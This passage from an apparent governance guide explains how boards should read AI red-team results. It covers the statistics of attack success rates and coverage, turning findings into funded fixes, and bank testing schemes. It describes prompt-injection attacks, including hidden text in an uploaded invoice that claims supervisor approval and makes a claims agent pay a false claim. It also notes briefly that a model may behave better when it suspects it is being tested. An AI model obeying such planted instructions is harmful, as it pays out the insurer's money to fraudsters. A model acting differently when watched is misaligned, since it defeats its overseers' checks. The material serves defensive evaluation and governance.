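| Statement | Calculation |
|---|---|
| "90% of combinations have no known breach" | (72 + 90) ÷ 180 |
| "Our defences held in 80% of tested combinations" | 72 ÷ 90 |
| "40% of combinations have held under attack" | 72 ÷ 180 |

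More than half of the apparent successes in the 90% figure are untested combinations. The plainest report gives all three counts: 18 breached, 72 held and 90 not tested.

If the testers had chosen combinations at random, directors could reasonably expect another 18 weak ones among those untested, since the red team broke 20% of those it tried. But testers rarely choose at random. The untested combinations are probably safer if the testers started where they suspected trouble, but could be much worse if they started with whatever was easy to reach. Without knowing how the testers chose, directors can say only that between 18 and 108 of the 180 combinations are weak, and that range assumes the 72 that held are sound.

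That assumption is generous, because a confirmed success proves that a weakness exists, while a failure shows only that these testers did not find one in the time they had. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a paper on automated red teaming, describes an earlier study of twelve defences for AI models. Most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but once the attackers adapted to the defence, they beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

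If a test crashes halfway, the combination is still untested, even if the red team spent a day on it. If the vendor replaces the model behind the chatbot in June, the March results describe a system that no longer exists. The cautious choice is to mark those combinations "not tested" again until someone repeats at least a sample of the attacks. Breaches should stay recorded as breaches until a retest shows that the repair works.

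The grid also covers each combination separately, but attackers can chain them, as they can with minor flaws in ordinary software. The 180 relevant combinations make 16,110 possible pairs, too many to test. A red team can instead start from the outcome the board fears most, such as a large false payment, and look for any route to it.

### Why "no successful attacks" is weak evidence

Suppose the red team attacks the insurer's chatbot 300 times and never succeeds. If each attempt were independent and had a 1% chance of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A success rate above 1% would therefore make the clean result quite unlikely, and statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. When there are many attempts and no successes, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts, which is known as the rule of three.

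The bound is the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. But if the true rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99.996% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 attempts on average would pass the 300-attempt test about three times in four, and the same attacker would still have a 63% chance of getting through.

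| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance that 1,000 attempts succeed, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | practically certain |
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 58,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

Adding up the attempts from many tests doesn't solve the problem. If the red team made 30 attempts on each of the 72 combinations that held, it could report 2,160 attacks without success and a bound of 0.14%, but that bound applies to each combination only if they all have the same chance of failing. For any one combination, there are still only 30 attempts, which give a bound of about 10%.

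Real attackers break the assumptions because they improve after each failure and choose the method most likely to work, including methods the testers never tried. The testers' attempts may also not be independent. If their 300 attempts were 30 rewordings of each of 10 ideas, they could provide little more evidence than 10 attempts, and the bound would be 26%. If the person or program judging the results misses one success in five, 300 attempts provide only about as much evidence as 240 scored correctly. And a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with customers.

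The table can also overstate the risk, because it describes a system that nobody watches. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts may trip an alarm, hit a message limit or lose the account. The insurer can therefore reduce its risk by detecting the fiftieth attempt instead of trying to lower p. Detection works best against attacks that go through the insurer's own systems one message at a time. It works less well if the attacker can practise on a copy of the same model elsewhere and arrive with an attack that works the first time.

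### When attack success rates can be compared

Red-team reports often give an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reached their goal. A board might use this rate to choose between two vendors, or to check whether this year's chatbot is safer than last year's. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons often have no sound basis. They consider a comparison meaningful if the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate accurately measures its own quantity.

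The most common mistake in reading red-team results is to confuse the share of goals reached with the share of attempts that succeeded. Published rates usually give the share of goals reached, and testers may try many times for each goal. Suppose testers pursue 100 forbidden goals with 50 attempts each, and 100 of the 5,000 attempts succeed, spread over 60 goals. The same test then has a success rate of 2% per attempt and 60% per goal.

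Chouldechova and colleagues found that a study of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, measured two attack methods differently. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. But for each goal, it took the best of 392 responses from its own method and a single response from the rival. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

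In their own experiments, the researchers sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 under 49 different settings. The success rate for a single try stayed at around 20% except at the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 tries rose with randomness. In another test, they sent the smallest Llama 2 chat model 160 plain requests, with no special technique, and tried each one 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 purpose-built methods scored 88% on that model, and most scored below 60%. The researchers warn that the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable because the two studies used different judges, but the result suggests that some sophisticated methods may add little beyond repeated tries.

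The second condition, accurate measurement, is not met if the test goals are poorly chosen. The 160 requests in that earlier study were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten in the political activity category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Answering the harmless ones would have made a model look unsafe.

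Measurement also fails if the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. The expected reported rate is

reported rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − true rate))

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge that scores them is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. A board would probably buy the first system, even though the two are equally safe.

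The distortion is worse when attacks rarely succeed. If the true success rate is 1% and the judge catches 90% of successes but counts 5% of failures as successes, the reported rate is nearly 6%, and most of the reported breaches are false. A person should therefore confirm each breach before the insurer spends money on it.

Most of the examples involve old models, but the argument rests on arithmetic and applies equally to new ones. Its proponents acknowledge that much red teaming aims only to show that a weakness exists, which requires one documented success, not a rate. If two vendors send the insurer success rates of 2% and 5%, its staff should ask how many tries each goal got, what counted as success, who chose the goals and how often the judge was wrong. If the answers differ much, the staff can't use the two rates to choose between the vendors.

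### Reporting coverage beside success rates

Even an accurate success rate is a poor measure of how many kinds of attack a red team tried. Damianakis and Psounis point out that a red team can score highly by repeating a few tricks that work, leaving the others untested. They argue that robustness is a worst-case property, since an attacker needs only one technique that works, so a test that leaves out the weakest spot will make the system look stronger than it is. They cite Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which the model withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts each, but only 36% when the attacker kept to one family of techniques. The general attacker hadn't exhausted that family despite its many attempts.

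AutoPI is designed to try a wide variety of attacks. It works from PIAtlas, its developers' own catalogue of prompt-injection techniques, which sorts them by how the attacker constructs the planted text. The version used has 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, an AI model writes an attack for every sub-technique in turn. The program then reworks the failed attacks, using notes from a judge role on why each one failed, and stops at the first success. In a different setting, AutoPI skips the catalogue and keeps refining one strong opening attack.

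The main test used AgentDojo, a standard set of 949 simulated tasks in which an AI agent reads planted text while doing something for a user, such as banking or booking travel. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with the benchmark's fixed attack and with recent attackers. These included PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies in advance, and Climbing the Hill, which trains its attacking model by trial and error.

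| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked (of 34) | Sub-techniques that worked (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 10.4% | 5 | 5 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, refining one attack | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| AutoPI, working through the catalogue | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |

The success rates compare the adaptive attackers under the same computing limit, while the technique counts come from longer runs that gave the rivals extra attempts. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's broad search, but over 99% of its successes relied on a claim of authority. A developer who saw only the success rates would call it the better test, and might fix that weakness while missing a dozen others.

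These runs also show how far real attempts depart from the assumptions behind the rule of three. Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of scenarios on its first attempt. If every scenario had the same chance of breaking on every attempt, ten attempts would have broken 99.6% of them, but 100 attempts broke only 87.4%. Some scenarios were much harder than others, and the model may have been unable to carry out a few of the planted tasks.

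Damianakis and Psounis define coverage as the share of techniques that worked at least once, whereas the insurer counts the combinations that somebody tried, whether or not the attack worked. The difference matters when the target is strong. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's broad search worked through the catalogue and broke only 6 of 97 scenarios, with 9 of the 34 techniques. That is a thorough test with a good result by the insurer's definition, but low coverage by Damianakis and Psounis's, under which a perfectly secure model would score zero. A board that receives a "technique coverage" of 26% has to ask which definition was used.

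The coverage figure also depends on the level of detail at which it is measured. The broad search against Qwen reached all 6 classes, 91% of the techniques and 59% of the sub-techniques, so the same run could be reported as complete coverage or as little more than half.

The evidence that AutoPI's attacks are more varied is good but not overwhelming. AutoPI writes its attacks from the same catalogue that Damianakis and Psounis use to score them. To guard against this bias, they had an AI model label every successful attack without being told which program wrote it. They also compared the programs at an equal number of successes, because more successes bring more techniques. At 98 successes each, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On a measure of variety that ignores the catalogue, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI over the full set of scenarios, though AutoPI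 led on those that the fixed attack couldn't break. The results against Haiku rest on a handful of successes per program, and Damianakis and Psounis didn't test the strongest models because of the expense.

Results from ASPIRE, another red-teaming system that Damianakis and Psounis describe, also support reporting both the success rate and the number of distinct vulnerabilities. A search that kept exploiting what worked had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept exploring had a rate of 40.0% and found 81. Narrow testing can also lead to repairs that don't protect against other attacks. In a separate study, training a model on attacks clustered around two templates made it slightly weaker against an unfamiliar family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

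### The case against coverage as a target

Critics have a serious point that coverage targets can draw testing away from the systems that matter most. Suppose the insurer's board sets a target of 65%, and the red team has time for either 30 quick tests on minor systems or 6 slow ones on the agent that pays claims. The quick tests raise coverage from 50% to 67%, while the slow ones raise it only to 53%, even though they examine the system that could lose the most money. A manager whose bonus depends on the target has an incentive to choose the quick tests. Coverage also rewards work on attacks already catalogued, and it counts one cursory attempt the same as a month of effort.

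A similar problem arises with "detection coverage", which companies commonly measure as the share of ATT&CK techniques for which their monitoring software has a rule. Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, examined the rules of three commercial products as of October 2022. The products appeared to cover between 48% and 55% of techniques. After the researchers removed rules rated low or medium risk, which security staff are less likely to act on, coverage fell to 25% or 26%. Some techniques are impractical to detect this way, and products that detected the same threat often labelled it as different techniques. The researchers concluded that coverage was a poor measure of what a product can detect.

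MITRE now makes a similar point about its own catalogue. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, explains that a company's chart may mark a technique green, meaning covered, when the company's rules would catch only two of the eight known ways to carry it out. Another company with the same green square might have far better defences. Feffer recommends keeping coverage but refining it by counting the distinct ways to carry out each technique and scoring how easily an attacker could evade each rule.

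The same remedy works for red teams, at least in part. Weights deal with the easy tests. If the agent's combinations count ten times, the 30 quick tests bring the insurer's coverage to 47%, while the 6 slow ones bring it to 56%. Recording the number of attempts and the range of techniques behind every "held" makes a lazy attempt visible. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds the balance into the search itself. It describes a program that looks for the most serious weaknesses it can find but must also reach a minimum level of coverage and variety, so it can't do well by repeating one trick or collecting trivial flaws. On one open model it found 47 confirmed weaknesses, compared with 12 found by human experts who could send the same number of queries. However, a category counts towards the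 minimum only if the program finds a weakness in it, which may be impossible on a well-defended system.

None of these refinements covers attacks that no catalogue contains. To find those, the red team needs some time to test without a list, which doesn't raise coverage and can lower it. If the testers found a new type of attack on one system that might also work on eight others, the insurer would add nine combinations to the grid, only one of them tested, and coverage would fall from 50% to 48% (91 ÷ 189). A manager with a coverage target would therefore have a reason not to look for new attacks. This is a strong reason for a board to use coverage to find out what nobody has tested, and to avoid tying anyone's pay to the percentage.

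## How a finding becomes a funded action

One of the red team's three attacks on the insurer's claims-payment agent succeeded. The testers uploaded a repair invoice with hidden text saying that a supervisor had already approved the claim, and the agent paid £900 into an account they controlled. The insurer's systems are still vulnerable. Someone has to confirm the finding, rate it, record it, weigh it against the company's other risks, choose a response, fund it and check that it worked. A finding can stall at any of these steps without anyone deciding to ignore it.

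### Confirming and rating the finding

A second tester should repeat the attack from the written record. The record should include the uploaded file, the model version and the agent's permissions at the time. It should also give the number of attempts, because an AI model can respond differently to the same input. At the insurer, the second tester tries the attack 20 times and the agent pays 7 times. (The insurer's figures are invented.) If the agent had never paid, the insurer could mark the finding "not reproduced" but shouldn't delete it, because an attack that works 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

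The testers know how easy the attack was but may not know what it could cost. If the same trick also made the marketing department's chatbot give a silly reply, a purely technical rating would score the two findings about the same. The head of claims and the fraud manager can tell them apart because they know what the agent does. They fear that a gang could get 500 false claims through, averaging £1,000 each, before anyone noticed. They put the chance of this at between 10% and 30% a year, so the expected loss is £50,000 to £150,000 a year.

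Those numbers are judgements, and the insurer should record them with the names of the people who made them. The agent pays 8,000 claims a year, about 32 per working day, so 500 false claims equal about 16 days of normal business. If the finance team would notice the extra payments within a week, the loss would be much smaller. Writing only "high" in the register would hide this assumption, so nobody could challenge it.

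### From one system's register to the whole company's

Staff next enter the risk in the agent's risk register. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) recommends registers as the usual way to communicate about risks, but advises organisations starting their first register to fix obvious problems without waiting to complete it.

A risk is broader than a finding. The finding is that one invoice made the agent pay, while the risk is that criminals will use hidden text to steal money. If the insurer records only the finding, engineers may block that invoice and close the entry without reducing the risk. For AI weaknesses that have no known fix, Sinha and colleagues recommend treating the flaw as a class and each attack as a separate vulnerability within it. The insurer could keep an entry for "hidden instructions in documents" open for as long as the agent reads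 documents from strangers, and open and close entries for individual attacks under it.

Senior staff then combine the registers. NIST describes adding the entries together, putting them on a common scale and ranking them. Small risks with the same cause can add up to a large one. Suppose five of the insurer's other systems have the same weakness, each with an expected loss of £12,000 a year, and the risk committee sees only risks above £50,000. None of the five would reach the committee alone, but together they come to £60,000. With the agent, the total is £110,000 to £210,000, and one program that strips hidden text from uploads might reduce the risk in all six systems.

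Getting departments to measure risks on a common scale is hard. If the IT department rates risks from 1 to 5 and the claims department uses pounds, nobody can add a rating of 4 to £12,000. NIST reports that when organisations convert cyber risks into money and add them up, they often do so in an ad hoc way and less rigorously than for other risks.

The combined list is the organisation-wide register, and its most significant entries, in order of priority, form what NIST calls a risk profile. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues describe this progression in a companion report. Executives use the profile to decide which risks to address, where to spend money and who should own each risk. It deliberately leaves out minor risks because directors can't usefully read 400 entries. But a risk rated too low in the system's register may drop out before any executive sees it.

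### Choosing a response

There are five basic responses to a risk. The table applies them to the agent.

| Response | What the insurer would do | Cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | Strip hidden text from uploads to all six systems | £30,000 once | Attackers may find other wording or hiding places |
| Limit | Have a claims handler approve every payment | £48,000 a year | Handlers may approve without looking |
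| Transfer | Buy insurance against the fraud | The premium | Covers the money, but the fraud still happens |
| Stop | Go back to paying claims by hand, at £15 each | £120,000 a year | Loses the benefit of the agent |
| Accept | Change nothing | Nothing now | Leaves an expected loss of £50,000 to £150,000 a year |

Human approval costs £48,000 a year, at £6 for each of the 8,000 claims the agent pays, mostly for the handler's time. That is only £2,000 less than the lowest estimate of the expected loss, and the comparison assumes that handlers catch every false claim. If they catch 80%, approval prevents expected losses of £40,000 to £120,000, so at the low end it costs more than it saves. At that catch rate, the chance of the fraud has to be at least 12% a year for approval to cover its cost.

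The case for approval is therefore good but not overwhelming on expected cost alone. The estimate excludes the cost of investigating the fraud and dealing with customers and regulators afterwards, which strengthens the case. A board may also reasonably prefer a certain cost of £48,000 to a small chance of losing £500,000 at once, depending on its risk appetite.

A cheaper limit might prevent most of the expected loss. If software stopped the agent after 50 payments a day, a gang could get about 18 false claims paid on a normal day. If finance staff spotted the fraud in a weekly check, the gang would get about 90 claims through, worth £90,000. The expected loss would fall to between £9,000 and £27,000 a year, assuming the weekly check catches the fraud, which nobody has tested either. The insurer decides to start human approval at once, because it needs no new software, while engineers build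 the payment cap and the program that strips hidden text.

The insurer could also have accepted the risk for a while. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025), written for financial firms that have completed its attack tests, allows a firm to delay fixing a finding if the risk is within its appetite or the cost would greatly outweigh the benefit, but the firm must justify the decision. That is a sensible rule for other organisations too, as long as somebody with the authority to accept the risk signs the justification.

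### Getting the action into a plan

Three existing practices can supply most of what a governance operating plan needs. One is the "plan of action and milestones" that US federal agencies keep for the weaknesses in each system. NIST defines it as a document that lists the tasks, the resources they require, the milestones and the scheduled completion dates. Managers can copy its open tasks into the quarterly plan almost unchanged.

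ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in organisations, requires top management to review the AI management system at intervals the organisation plans. The review covers progress on earlier actions, trends in faults and corrections, and the results of monitoring and audits. Management must then decide on improvements and any changes needed. If the insurer holds this review every quarter, those decisions can become new entries, changed budgets or later deadlines in the plan. An annual review would meet the standard but be too slow for the agent.

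NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk, lists three oversight outcomes: leaders review the results of their risk strategy and adjust it, check that the strategy covers the organisation's requirements and risks, and evaluate how well the organisation manages cyber risk. These longer-term questions fit the annual plan. If the insurer's engineers repaired every finding on time but hidden text kept working against new systems, the quarterly reports would look good, and leaders should use the annual review to ask why the company keeps buying systems with the same weakness.

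If the insurer sets budgets each autumn, a finding confirmed in March may still have to wait until the following January for money. A reserve for risks that emerge during the year avoids this delay, and NIST's series of reports includes guidance on setting one up. Without a reserve, the owner has to take the money from something else, and the plan should record where it came from.

The insurer's entry for the hidden-text finding might read as follows.

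| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Hidden text in an uploaded document makes the claims agent pay a false claim |
| Evidence | Worked in 7 of 20 repeat attempts, 1 March 2027 |
| Expected loss if nothing changes | £50,000 to £150,000 a year (500 claims × £1,000, judged 10% to 30% likely) |
| Response now | A claims handler approves every payment from 8 March 2027 |
| Response later | Payment cap and removal of hidden text, both working by 30 June 2027 |
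| Owner | Head of claims for the risk and the approvals, head of engineering for the software |
| Budget | £48,000 a year for approvals, released at £12,000 a quarter, and £30,000 for the text-stripping program, from the risk reserve |
| Check on the approvals | Red team plants 50 false claims by 30 April, and handlers should catch at least 45 |
| Condition for closing | Retest by 31 July, using new kinds of hidden instruction as well as the original invoice |
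| Review | Risk committee, September 2027 |

Releasing the approval money quarterly gives the head of claims a reason to finish the repair. If the July retest goes well, the insurer can stop the approvals and save about half of the annual cost. If the repair is late, the extra £12,000 a quarter appears in the plan, where the committee can see what the delay costs.

### Retesting and closing

The insurer should close a finding only after somebody has attacked the repaired system again, though engineers often regard it as finished once they install the repair. The retest needs new attacks of the same kind, because a filter may recognise only the original invoice's wording. Preferably, someone who didn't build the repair should write them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also recommends checking that the repair hasn't created new problems. For example, a strict filter might strip harmless footnotes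 from genuine invoices and cause the insurer's agent to reject honest customers.

The insurer also has to test its handlers, because someone who approves 32 payments a day, nearly all of them genuine, may soon stop reading them carefully. The plan therefore includes 50 planted false claims. If the handlers catch only 25, their approval prevents half the expected loss, or £25,000 to £75,000, and may no longer be worth the £48,000 it costs. The insurer would then have to bring forward the payment cap or give the handlers a better way to check claims.

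A closed entry may also need to be reopened. If the vendor replaces the model behind the agent in August, the insurer should reopen the entry and keep it open until the red team has repeated a sample of the attacks and seen them fail.

### What to do about a gap

The agent has 12 relevant untested combinations, which don't fit into this process. When staff rated the invoice attack, they knew that the method worked and had to judge only whether criminals would use it. For the untested combinations, they don't know whether any method works.

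They could guess from the red team's results across the company, where it breached 20% of the combinations it tested. If each of the 12 combinations had the same chance of being weak, independently of the others, the chance of at least one weakness would be 93%. If the agent's builders had been more careful and the chance were 5% each, the figure would be 46%. Nobody has measured the actual chance for these combinations. A manager who enters "medium" as a compromise therefore has no evidence for that rating, and one who enters "low" because nothing has gone wrong is wrongly assuming that a lack of known incidents shows the agent is safe.

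A risk manager could fairly object to leaving gaps unrated, since every register contains guesses, including the 10% to 30% for the fraud, and a gap with no rating will drop out of a list ranked by rating. The insurer can prevent this by keeping gaps in a separate list, ranked by the worst plausible consequence, which it knows. The agent can send money and read customer files, so its gaps come first.

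The insurer can respond to a gap by testing it, restricting the system until somebody has tested it, or openly accepting the risk for a fixed time. It can also combine these responses. Suppose 8 of the 12 untested attacks would cause a false payment if they worked. Handlers already approve every payment, which limits this risk at no extra cost. Three other attacks would leak customer records, which payment approval doesn't prevent, so engineers restrict the agent to the claim it is working on. The last would flood the agent with enormous documents until claims stall. The insurer accepts this risk until the end of September because staff can pay claims by hand for a few days.

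| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gap | 12 of 15 relevant attack types never tried on the claims agent |
| Rating | None, because there is no evidence of likelihood |
| Worst plausible consequence | £500,000 in false payments, or a leak of customer records |
| Response | Test all 12, starting with the 8 that could cause false payments |
| Restrictions until tested | Handlers approve every payment, and the agent can open only the current claim from 31 March 2027 |
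| Accepted for now | Flooding with large documents, until 30 September 2027, signed by the chief operating officer |
| Owner | Chief information security officer |
| Budget | £24,000 for testing (2 days each at £1,000 a day) and £4,000 for the access change |
| Deadline | 6 tests by 30 June and 6 by 30 September 2027 |
| If a deadline passes | The agent stops paying claims and the matter goes to the risk committee |

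The last row matters most because without it the insurer could move the deadline every quarter, and a temporary acceptance would become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The two entries also depend on each other. If the head of claims ends the approvals in July because the invoice attack no longer works, the insurer loses its restriction on any of the eight payment attacks still untested. The plan should therefore keep the approvals until the red team has also finished those eight tests and the insurer has dealt with whatever the team finds.

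### How banks do it

Attack tests of banks and other financial firms are the most fully specified real-world example of this process. The UK's scheme, CBEST, has run since 2014. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial firms to undergo these tests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which the Commission modelled on the ECB's TIBER-EU scheme.

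Before the test starts, EU rules require a firm to list all its critical or important functions, such as taking payments or settling trades, and give a reason for each one it leaves out of the test. Its management body, which in many companies is the board, must approve this scoping document. The testers then attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks, using at least three scenarios. If they get stuck, the firm's small control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that one strong outer defence doesn't leave everything behind it untested.

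After the attack ends, the firm and its testers work to a timetable.

| Step | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the defenders that it was a test | Control team lead | After the attack ends |
| Red team report | Testers | 4 weeks after the attack ends |
| Blue team report | Defenders | 10 weeks after the attack ends |
| Joint replay of the attack | Testers and defenders | 10 weeks after the attack ends |
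| Confirm that both reports are complete | Authority | None given |
| Summary of findings and remediation plan | Firm | 8 weeks after the confirmation |
| Attestation | Authority | None given |

The red team's report covers the routes that failed as well as those that worked, the causes of the successful attacks, and the priority of each repair. The defenders then go through the same steps and list what they detected, with log entries as evidence. Comparing the two reports shows gaps that neither side could find alone. For example, if the testers copied a customer database on Tuesday and the defenders' first log entry is from Friday, the firm has a finding about detection as well as access.

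In the replay, attackers and defenders repeat their actions together. They also hold a "purple team" exercise, in which they cooperate openly and can explore what the testers couldn't reach during the attack. This is a modest but useful way to close gaps while the people who know most about them are still together.

The summary for the authority contains the scope and the reasons for it, the attack routes, the targets that the testers did and didn't reach, any leg-ups, the weaknesses and their causes, and an outline of the repairs. The remediation plan is more detailed. For each finding, it must give the shortcoming, its root cause, the proposed measures with their priority and expected completion, the staff responsible, the risks of not acting and, where relevant, the risks of the repair itself. The ECB's guidance adds that one person at management level should own the whole plan. It also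 says that if the testers got in through an unpatched server, the firm should patch the server and address the root cause by strengthening its patching process.

Neither the Commission's list nor the ECB's includes a budget or a retest, so a bank could submit a complete plan with an owner and a date for every finding but no money for any of them. The insurer's entries are better in this respect, but adding the root cause would improve them. For example, the insurer might ask why it gave the agent the power to pay claims before anyone had tested it.

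The timetable is also slow. A weakness found in the first week of a 12-week attack could wait another 29 weeks, plus the authority's reading time, before the remediation plan is due. Attackers can now exploit some newly announced flaws within a day. A firm can repair a weakness sooner, but doing so during the attack might alert the defenders, who aren't supposed to know about the test. The firm should decide beforehand which findings are serious enough to justify spoiling the test.

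At the end, the authority issues the attestation, which gives the dates, the functions tested, the kind of testers used and the documents the authority examined. It also names any function in scope that went untested. It doesn't have to list the weaknesses or confirm that the firm has repaired them. Another company shown an attestation can conclude that a proper test took place, but not that the firm's security is good.

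CBEST follows similar steps but does more after the plan is written. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a typical project lasts 9 to 12 months. The test report includes a summary for the board. In a review workshop, the testers describe what else they could have achieved with more time and any threats outside the scope, which the firm might test later. The final plan should reflect the views of the board and risk owners, and the firm should use the findings to look for similar weaknesses in untested areas. Supervisors then track the repairs for 6 to 12 months or longer, and the firm must formally confirm when it has closed each action. Repeated checking by an outsider is probably the most valuable part of the scheme, and an ordinary company has to assign someone to do it, such as an internal auditor.

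### Whether the findings get fixed

UK regulators publish an anonymised summary of CBEST findings, and much the same weaknesses appear each year. Bank of England (2025) covers 13 assessments. The table compares it with the two previous reports.

| Weakness | Bank of England, 2023 | Bank of England, 2024 | Bank of England, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed passwords | In easily accessible internal stores | In plain text and on shared drives | In spreadsheets and open shared drives |
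| Poorly divided networks | Corporate networks | "Flat" networks with few internal barriers | Critical systems not separated |
| Weak detection | Too little logging | Poorly tuned monitoring software | Poorly tuned monitoring and alerts |
| Revealing job descriptions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reports can't show whether firms fix what the testers find, because each one covers only the firms tested in that cycle. If 13 different firms were tested every year and each repaired everything, the next 13 could still have weak passwords. The reports also don't give the number of firms with each weakness, so the sentence about passwords could stay the same even if the share of firms with weak ones fell from 12 in 13 to 4 in 13.

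The same caution applies to improved scores. The firms also rate their own work on threat intelligence, meaning information about likely attackers. Day-to-day threat intelligence operations were among the lowest-scoring areas in 2023 and 2024, and the highest-scoring in 2025. This shift could reflect real progress, a change in the firms tested or more generous scoring.

The repetition shows that publishing the lessons hasn't been enough to remove these faults from the firms tested later, although the regulators publish them partly for that purpose. The 2025 report also warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place, and advises firms to check that a repair works and reduces exposure, not just that it has been installed. This advice suggests that some firms don't check, but the regulators don't say how common the problem is.

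Following the same firms over time would give better evidence. Regulators could measure the share of findings that firms close by the agreed date, the share that pass a retest and the share that reappear in the firm's next test. Supervisors already receive confirmation of each closure, so they could probably publish the first share without naming firms. The insurer can calculate all three. If it closes 15 of its 18 breaches on time but 5 of those 15 reappear within a year, it has fixed only 10.

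### The missing loop in AI red teaming

Testers of AI systems often work without these procedures. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that organisations need a clear process for tracking findings, ranking them, acting on them and verifying the repairs, and that without it red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". The paper recommends this process but doesn't count how many organisations lack it. It also reasonably points out that an organisation need not address every risk its red team finds, since knowing how a system might fail is useful in itself. The bank schemes also allow this, provided that somebody records the decision.

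Sinha and colleagues found that AI red teams often have no explicit arrangements for holding the parties to account. In cyber security, the testers and the owner normally agree on rules of engagement beforehand, covering the scope, the limits and how to report findings. The testers then have to demonstrate the weakness and argue fairly for its importance, and the owner has to work with them on a response. In one case they describe, researchers found a way to extract training data from AI models. OpenAI patched the weakness after the researchers reported it, but Google later released models that had it too, which better coordination might have prevented. The insurer could make the same mistake internally if the team that repairs the claims agent doesn't tell the team buying the next one about the weakness.

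For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. They found that organisations often tested a product just before release, when it was difficult to use the results in the design. A serious finding at that stage could also delay the launch. One tester at an outsourcing firm, who said leaders "want the blue team to win," recalled that they first saw marketing potential in the fake disaster news his team had produced, but eventually became furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

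Other interviewees had at least part of a process for turning findings into fixes. One analysed his results, wrote a report and sent suggested improvements to the relevant departments. Another's team worked out where and how to fix each problem. Red and blue roles often overlapped, so the person who found a weakness might also propose the repair. This can speed up repairs, but it leaves nobody independent to confirm that they work. The study by Ren and colleagues had a small sample that included university researchers and many people with less than a year's experience, so we can't tell from it how common these practices are elsewhere.

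The papers make a good case that the loop is often missing, but they don't measure how often. Many AI teams could copy the basic parts of the bank schemes without a regulator by setting a deadline for the report, replaying the attacks with the engineers, and naming an owner for each finding. They should agree on these steps before testing starts, because afterwards the people whose product failed have a reason to argue about the process.

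## What belongs in a board briefing

The insurer's plan entries are detailed enough for its managers to act on, but its directors have many other subjects to cover at the same meeting. Security chiefs typically get about 30 minutes with their boards, according to Georgia CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026). In that time, a briefing has to support the decisions that only the board can make, such as accepting a possible loss above the limit it has set, and give directors enough evidence to challenge management on everything else.

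### The nine items

The British and Australian guidance for directors doesn't include a model briefing, but most of the contents follow from it.

The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025) lists 22 actions for the boards of medium and large organisations. One is to require formal reports at least every quarter, choose which measures to track and agree a tolerance for each, in line with the board's risk appetite. A tolerance is a limit beyond which somebody has to act. The insurer's directors can judge the 52 hours that staff took to restore the claims service only because they had agreed on a limit of 24. In 16 of the actions, directors have to "gain assurance" of something. The Code defines this as getting confidence or verification that controls work, often through audits, reviews or outside checks. Red-team results fit that definition much better than a manager's description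 of the controls.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in its guidance with AICD, suggests four opening questions for boards to discuss with management: how vulnerable the organisation is to AI-enabled attacks, where minor weaknesses could combine into a major incident, whether the basic protections are under control, and whether the business could keep running during a serious incident. The sub-questions are more useful for a briefing because many of them have factual answers. One is whether the organisation is putting off repairs because a weakness seemed minor, which the insurer could answer with a list of dates.

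Vendors' claims need particular care. APRA found that boards of large financial firms relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries, without examining risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. It also found gaps in what security testing covered, both for the firms' own AI and for attacks that use AI. A vendor's claim that its model blocks 99% of hidden instructions belongs under "tested and held" only if the insurer has repeated the test or seen exactly how the vendor ran it.

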